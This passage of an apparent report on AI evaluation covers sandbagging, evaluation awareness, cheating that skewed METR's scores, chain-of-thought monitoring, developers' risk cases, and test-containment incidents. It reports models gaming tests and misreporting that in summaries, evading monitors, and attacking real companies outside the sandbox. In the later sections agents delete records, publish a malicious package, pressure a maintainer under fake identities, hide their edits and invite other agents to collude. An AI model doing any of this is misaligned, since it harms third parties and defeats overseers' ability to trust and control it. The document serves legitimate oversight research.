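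Evaluators can also check for deliberate underperformance by looking for scores below chance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing should get about 25% right. A score far below that over many questions suggests that the model can identify the correct answers and is avoiding them. Clinical psychologists use the same principle to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always chose option B would score about 25% if the correct answers were evenly spread, so the check would miss it. The check is also of little use for hacking or research tasks, which have no such guessing rate.

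OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instructed the model to underperform in those tests, so they are evidence about how well it can hide poor effort, not how often it would choose to.

### When a model recognises the test

A model must recognise tests in order to hold back only on them. GPT-6 Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at its highest reasoning effort. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

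These rates are hard to compare between exercises. Two months earlier, Apollo had reported 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The later figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7%, presumably because the tests, the settings or the version differed. Apollo also pointed out that a low rate is ambiguous, because a model may notice the test without writing that it has.

A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines tests of propensity more than other tests. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that with so much evaluation awareness, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. It had similar doubts about Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October. When Apollo asked that model whether it was in an evaluation, the model's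 chain of thought included a greeting to the evaluators reading it.

Capability tests are more robust to a model knowing that it is being tested. If a model knows it is taking a hacking test and does its best, its score is still a good measure of its ability. The score becomes misleading when the model also has a reason to do badly or misunderstands what the evaluator wants. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misunderstood the purpose of the evaluation in about 70% of samples.

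More realistic tests should make it harder for models to recognise that they are being evaluated. OpenAI replays real tasks from its employees and lets the new model take the next turn. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of these cases, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models tell evaluations from real use and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. It works with any test compatible with AISI's Inspect software, so an evaluator could find out which of its tests models recognise most easily and rewrite those first.

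### Hard enough, but not too hard

When a model passes nearly every test, evaluators have few failures to learn from. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, so that result provides very little evidence about the upper limit of its hacking ability.

The few failures that remain may also be due to faults in the test. According to a comment in *tdko's shortform*, GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes could have been 161 minutes without spurious failures. OpenAI stopped using one of its own research tests partly because some problems were unsolvable under test conditions, so no model could have scored 100%.

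Adding harder tasks makes the estimate more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with METR's original task collection and 2.3 times with the enlarged Time Horizon 1.1 collection.

A test can also be too hard to support the conclusion someone draws from it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts. AISI judged it capable of attacking at least small company networks with weak security once it had access. The Zero Energy result was relevant only to well-defended companies, so it did not show that the model was no threat to companies in general.

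### How GPT-5.6 Sol got three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that results can depend heavily on scoring, even when the evaluator has a good version of the model and a large set of tasks. The model's record rate of detected cheating led to three very different estimates.

| How METR counted detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
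| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The numbers are so far apart because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if those four attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

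With a slope of 0.6, curves through these points would give 50% time horizons of about 6 hours in the first case, 16 in the second and 43 in the third. Four disputed runs out of ten would be enough to change the result sevenfold, because the curve falls slowly with each doubling of task length.

GPT-5.6 Sol's real results were more extreme. When METR counted cheating as failure, the model failed enough long tasks for the curve to cross 50% at 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that this put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. When METR counted cheating as success, the model failed too few tasks for the curve to fall to 50% within the range of METR's tasks. The figure of more than 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation beyond METR's longest tasks.

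Leaving out the suspicious runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit. The curve then depended mainly on shorter tasks and the few remaining long ones, which many different curves fitted about equally well. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. For comparison, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

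Each way of counting cheating also rests on an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task without it. Counting cheating as failure is right if the model cheated because it was stuck, but underestimates a model that took a shortcut through a task it could have solved. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as the same as working it out. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that those tasks were no harder for the model than others of the same length. If the model cheated mostly when it was stuck, leaving them out also overestimates its ability.

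The standard method seems the best of the three for measuring software skill, because it gives credit only for work the model has shown it can do. For the same reason, its score is a poor upper limit on what the model can do. Some of the cheating also took skill. For example, hiding code in a submission to reveal the test's checks is a small exploit, and an evaluator interested in hacking might well count it as evidence of ability.

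The cheating rate depends on the test. METR measured a record rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI saw attempted cheating in 12% of the model's samples in its cyber tests, slightly less than the 15% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggested that training the model to be more persistent could have led it to keep pursuing a task by means the test did not allow. This is plausible, and if it is right, the problem will probably return, because developers have strong commercial reasons to want persistent agents.

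### Reading transcripts and withholding numbers

The most basic remedy is to read the transcript, the full record of what the model did. This helps evaluators catch false successes as well as false failures. In a test that asked models to predict which proteins bind together, OpenAI did not tell them how many of the five candidates were correct. Transcripts showed that some early versions of a model had worked out the number from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

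Transcripts also cast doubt on GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. The break-in succeeded, but it was not evidence of the skill the task was meant to measure. On another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public scoring program did not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it had a second AI agent check each solution.

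A model's chain of thought can reveal cheating that is not apparent from its actions. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. The model described some of its strategies as cheating in its reasoning, but often played them down or left them out in its summaries for the user. AISI found that monitors that read the reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only the actions.

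Reading a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating is becoming a less reliable check. AISI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, an ability that could help them hide things. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing any reasoning. Astra had less control over longer reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. An admission of cheating in the chain of thought is still strong evidence, but evaluators can now infer less from the absence of one.

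METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since a developer that catches and reports obvious faults would probably notice worse ones. But METR also worries that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release could not show whether they had done so or were actually behaving better.

When a result is too uncertain to report as a single figure, an evaluator can give a range or decline to give a result. METR published its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A range is useful if every value in it would lead to the same decision. A range of 75 to 350 minutes might be narrow enough for a model that is far from dangerous. A range from 11 hours to more than 270 hours is too wide, but publishing it with the reasons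 is better than publishing 11.3 hours alone, because many readers would have taken that figure for a measurement.

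## From test results to a judgement of risk

Even a trustworthy test score doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. A model that can break into a company's network may do no damage, because it never tries or because something stops it. A developer can therefore argue that the danger is low because the model is unable to cause the harm, would not try to, or would be stopped by safeguards. Capability tests provide direct evidence only about whether the model is able to cause harm, and developers relied on the inability argument for as long as their models kept failing those tests.

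### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks turn the argument from inability into a rule by setting capability thresholds, below which ordinary safeguards are supposed to be enough. Google DeepMind still argues this way about automated AI research. FutureSearch noted that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for such research as not reached. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about hacking, because it rated its GPT-6.2 models Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, and released them. Its case for releasing them has to rest on safeguards and on how the models behave.

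Outsiders have examined Anthropic's threshold for automated research more closely than its other thresholds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can cross it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have brought without it. This is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, since progress also depends on things such as computing power. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

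Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record all critical AI development work and to use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment, meaning how well their aims match what people intend. The policy contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for dropping earlier promises to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

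### Opus 4: a model too weak to be dangerous

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, which it defined as misaligned actions, taken on the model's own initiative, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes to such an outcome, including poisoning the training data of future models and influencing decisions inside a government. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identifies three general claims behind the company's case:

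- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

METR fully agreed with the claim about unreliability and mostly agreed with the other two. It thought Opus 4 could have learned to pursue bad aims without ever writing about them in its chain of thought. It also thought the model might recognise alignment tests without any visible reasoning, which would make good behaviour on those tests less reassuring. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

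The argument therefore depended on the model's weakness more than the list of claims suggests. That weakness was reassuring in itself, and it also made the gaps in the evidence about concealment and goals tolerable. The same gaps would be more worrying for a stronger model. METR anticipated this problem and recommended developing ways to establish an upper limit on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. By June 2026, METR could not establish such a limit for Claude Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks.

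In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible, and found several of the supporting claims weak. Some of its confidence came from the model's record over the weeks it had already been in public use.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. But the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic used a survey of 16 of its own staff to support the claim.

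The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why this was weak evidence.

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The published result would have been the same if every respondent had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

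The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned that people may be poor judges of how AI affects their work, which it had seen in its own controlled trials with software developers.

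Five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it received only summaries of these exchanges. The procedure was still lopsided, because only staff who had overestimated the model got a chance to correct themselves.

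One of the five never gave the lower answer. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question and counted the response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up, and one did not answer directly.

METR's most important objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could greatly speed up research well before that. If models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other sciences.

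METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own test results and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 substantially automating any dangerous field of science. The second kind of evidence could not have existed on the day of release. A developer that releases a model and then cites the absence of disaster is testing the model's safety on the public, which works only if the first problems to appear are small.

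METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one survey respondent had not answered directly and to describe the scaffold improvements as "modest". METR wrote a second version of its review that took these corrections into account, but it recommends the original. Neither correction strengthens the survey or the argument. The threshold Anthropic used in its August report covers acceleration short of full automation, which meets METR's main objection, whether or not the objection prompted it.

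### A factor of two

A threshold defined by the pace of progress is closer to the actual danger than one defined by a model's test scores, but it is harder to measure. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic added that it was plausible the true factor exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97.

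The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any reasonable margin of error, so it cannot show which side of the threshold the company was on. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed" for the mid-July models. METR thought that describing the factor as about two would have informed readers better than describing it as less than two.

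METR reviewed the August report as part of a broader assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered only progress on well-specified tasks, the kind that models are best at.

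On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the amendment covers the company's direction. Acting on a forecast also makes sense, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see its basis, and Anthropic did not publish which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

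### When the argument rests on behaviour and safeguards

The August report also gives an example of an argument about misalignment that no longer rests mainly on the models' inability to cause harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but most of the other claims concern behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic argues that known faults should cause little harm, that severe hidden misalignment present in all situations is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from a fault that appears only in some situations.

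Anthropic is less confident about the worst case, in which a model has severe hidden misalignment in all situations. It considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case. Its judgement of risk therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

Anthropic supports that claim with four pieces of evidence, each of which it rates as weaker than the conclusion. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, experience with earlier models and the alignment tests. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training. Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they do not share the same weakness. If models can recognise tests, the alignment tests are less reliable, and so is the experience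 with earlier models, which passed through similar tests. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

According to Mowshowitz's October article, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR questioned the methods in this part of the report but agreed that the risk was low. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had raised its own estimate from very low to low.

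The incident in that headline shows a weakness in any case built on safeguards, since a filter can be off for one group of users without anyone noticing. For eleven months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on conversations with contractors, and Anthropic had to correct the verdict it had given in February. Outsiders who review such a case need to test whether the safeguards are running, as well as whether they would be adequate. METR had not reviewed the biological sections of the February report.

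### Four companies instead of one model

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information on how the company used and monitored them. The companies could withdraw without public notice and redact their own information.

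METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

| | Question | Finding for early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What harmful actions could agents carry out? | They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents |
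| Motive | Might they attempt such actions? | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no extreme attempts to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could fail |

The scheme is useful because a strength under one heading can offset a weakness under another. An agent with the ability and the inclination to misbehave is less dangerous if someone reads its reasoning. The scheme also requires the assessor to consider evidence that capability tests leave out. METR gave little weight to benchmarks of behaviour or staged demonstrations when it assessed motive. It relied more on real incidents, including ones that the companies reported privately, and on the incentives that training creates.

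METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR did not find that such a deployment had happened. When the agents broke rules, their motive was mostly to finish a task or to appear to have finished it. That motive could still lead to a rogue deployment, for example if an agent launched unauthorised copies of itself to get a job done.

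Much of the reassurance came from monitoring. The most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read it would probably notice a plan to misbehave. To test this, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

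That inference is probably more outdated than the rest of the report, because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra depend less on written reasoning and have more control over it. METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to shut down, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Does testing before release come too late?

METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk because, in the words of a title on its *Updates* page, "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment". A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do. During that time the model could sabotage research or speed up the development of its successor, and thieves could steal it. A test in the last two weeks before launch would not detect any of this in time.

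Anthropic's own analysis supports METR's view on misalignment. In the August report, the company judged that misaligned models were less likely to cause a catastrophe when used by customers than when used by the company itself. That is plausible, because an agent inside the company may work on the code, training data and security of future models. Anthropic also describes a review before it uses a model internally, which moves the check to a more sensible time.

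The argument is much weaker for misuse. Most criminals cannot use a model for hacking until it is released. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot reverse the release or add safeguards later, so a test before release is the last one that can prevent harm.

Periodic assessments have their own timing problem. METR published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May, nine weeks after the period it covered, and by then Claude Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated network that no earlier model had managed. A bad test result before a release can also influence the company's decision about the release, but a periodic report isn't tied to any decision, so the company can read it and change nothing. Periodic assessments seem better suited to dangers inside the company, but they do not replace testing before release, and they would have more effect if a poor result obliged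 the company to act.

### What outside findings have changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 could not have delayed those models, because both models were already on the market when the reviews began. Third-party evaluation most clearly affects what developers know and write about their own systems.

The best example comes from the 2025 sabotage review. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. Such training could teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them, which affects whether monitoring can be trusted. Anthropic first replied that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later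 described publicly how it had dealt with such pressure in several models and suggested steps to reduce it in future ones.

That review also led to many smaller improvements. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, even though METR had added some new ones. OpenAI also changed its experiments on gpt-oss after outside reviewers criticised them. These changes were worthwhile because they improved the evidence for a decision, but they did not necessarily change the decision itself.

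Test attacks on monitoring systems are more likely to lead directly to changes in a safeguard. METR's exercises at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October each found several new vulnerabilities, and a company can act on these findings without first agreeing about the overall level of risk.

It is harder to say whether METR influenced Anthropic's decision in November that it had met its threshold. Anthropic announced this five days after METR published its view that the company might have crossed the threshold by July. But Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and its staff had been discussing the same data with METR before then. The two organisations may have persuaded each other, or each may have drawn its own conclusion from the data.

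## Keeping cyber tests away from real systems

Containment means the technical barriers that keep a model under test away from real systems. The main barrier is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can attack whatever it finds without reaching anyone outside the test. Cyber tests depend on containment more than most tests because the evaluator tells a capable model to break into something, removes the filters that would normally stop it, and leaves it to work for hours. These conditions make the result more informative but also make a flaw in the sandbox more dangerous.

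A completely sealed sandbox may understate what a model could do for a criminal, because real attackers download tools and look things up online. For this reason, the UK's AISI deliberately left internet access on in a July 2026 test, whereas Irregular had left it on by mistake.

### An open connection at Irregular

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Irregular was not involved in that incident, but the news led Anthropic to search its own records for similar ones. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search, which covered 141,006 test runs, began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents in which Claude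 models had entered real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. When it published its findings, it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges set in fictional companies. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, so about six months passed between the first known break-in and the discovery.

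Anthropic considered the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 the most damaging. Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic's later summary, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

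In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that routinely inspect new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

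Three other developers disclosed similar incidents over the next seven weeks.

| Developer | When the tests ran | Public disclosure | Reported effect on real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 30 July; January case in September | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted, malicious package online for an hour |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | One website exploited |
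| Meta | Early July | 5 August | Information accessed and a website's database changed |
| Google | May | 18 September | Three companies' systems entered; no damage, according to Google |

OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Its model attacked a website that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for it. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Google's model guessed passwords in one run and used login details it found exposed online in two others, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

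Such break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 runs, based on the six cases that Anthropic found in July. But Irregular typically makes thousands of runs before a release, and at the same break-in rate, 5,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one. The risk also varies widely between scenarios. Four of the six cases came from the scenario whose target had a real namesake, so one badly designed scenario can be far riskier than the average.

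### Irregular's explanation

According to Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, the scenario with the name clash tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company reach sensitive data. Irregular's staff had checked the fictional name against existing companies and websites, but missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the target's name and simulated addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation. Break-ins usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway.

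Irregular traced the problem to a single scenario and described the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". That is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three fictional scenarios, only one of which involved the name clash. The common factor was the open internet connection. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. He also noted that Irregular had not made clear whether it overlooked the real domain or the domain became relevant only after the scenario was written. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would directly address only the second possibility.

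In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for these tests and that the company fixed this the same day. He also cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, which relays an interview with Bloomberg. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. That leaves little time to check the environment first, and developers presumably have some say in the deadline.

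### Whether the models behaved badly

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they had some reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September Anthropic revised this view after a longer analysis. It concluded that the models had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task, and that their reasoning was biased towards interpretations that let them continue.

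Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided that it was probably on a simulated internet. To check how well the evidence supported that belief, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

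Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, changing the evidence the model saw. When that evidence included signs of a real network, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. If it had acted only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. An explicit message that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

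The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model's decision to stop, which had been the most encouraging detail in July, may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most replays.

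Anthropic found no attempt in these cases to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. It has studied the January case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth than the others. METR agreed to investigate all four cases independently, initially for eight weeks.

Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned. That may be right if the model really stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. But Anthropic reached a similar verdict about its own models in July and had to revise it within weeks. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Google's verdict would be more convincing if it were based on similar replay experiments.

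### The British tests

AISI's incident was different because the agents had internet access by design. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one challenge 122 times across seven models and two versions of a cyber range. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, across nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). Many of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are poor evidence of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere.

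In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore applies only to the Irregular cases, and Anthropic planned a separate assessment of this one. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

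On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told the code-hosting platform GitHub and contacted others affected before it published its account on 4 August. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

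The British case makes it harder to blame the models' conduct entirely on being told they were offline. AISI's prompt also named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but gave no rules for using the open internet. Anthropic suggested in July that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept its own models off the internet, but the British tests suggest that partial limits are not enough.

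In both sets of incidents, some tasks were broken or seemed to be. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. At Irregular, Opus 4.7 and the research model struggled to reach their simulated targets, and the early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A persistent agent with an impossible task will keep looking for other routes, and an open internet connection provides many. This is only part of the explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

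### Who was at fault

Irregular was at fault for how it configured its tests. It ran hacking tests on machines without verifying that they were isolated, and the target's name belonged to someone else. It could have found the open connection by trying to reach an outside website from each machine before starting.

Anthropic could have run the same check. It acknowledged that both companies could also have monitored the runs live and read more of the transcripts. Its prompts set no limit on where the model could look for the flag. In the spring, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a large security programme. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

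The models' conduct is a separate failure, but the developer that trained them is also responsible for it. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted area.

Proper isolation would probably have prevented every incident at Irregular, and Anthropic agrees. The evaluator's configuration is therefore the most urgent thing to fix in current tests. The models' conduct will matter more as they get better at finding ways out of the test environment. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents today but might not be enough for stronger models.

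### One supplier for four developers

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed a single underlying issue behind the four developers' disclosures. The disclosures had at first looked like evidence that models from four companies had separately gone out of control. Constantin argues that the incidents were therefore more about managing suppliers than about what models can do. Supplier management is a fair explanation of how the models got online, but it does not explain why some of them carried on after seeing signs that their targets were real.

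Developers that share a specialist evaluator get scenarios they might not build themselves, and a fault found by one client can be fixed for all of them. Irregular told the other affected developers about the problem in late July, within days of hearing from Anthropic. But a single mistake can expose several developers' most capable models at once, and none of the developers noticed this one for months. Each apparently relied on Irregular's assurance that the tests were sealed.

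Irregular's duty to its clients also affected how much the public learned. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August the company refused to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. By then, Google knew that it had been affected too. Irregular later said it had timed its account to follow its clients' statements. Such discretion is normal for a contractor, but it left the decision to disclose with companies that had a reason to delay.

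### Telling the victims and settling liability

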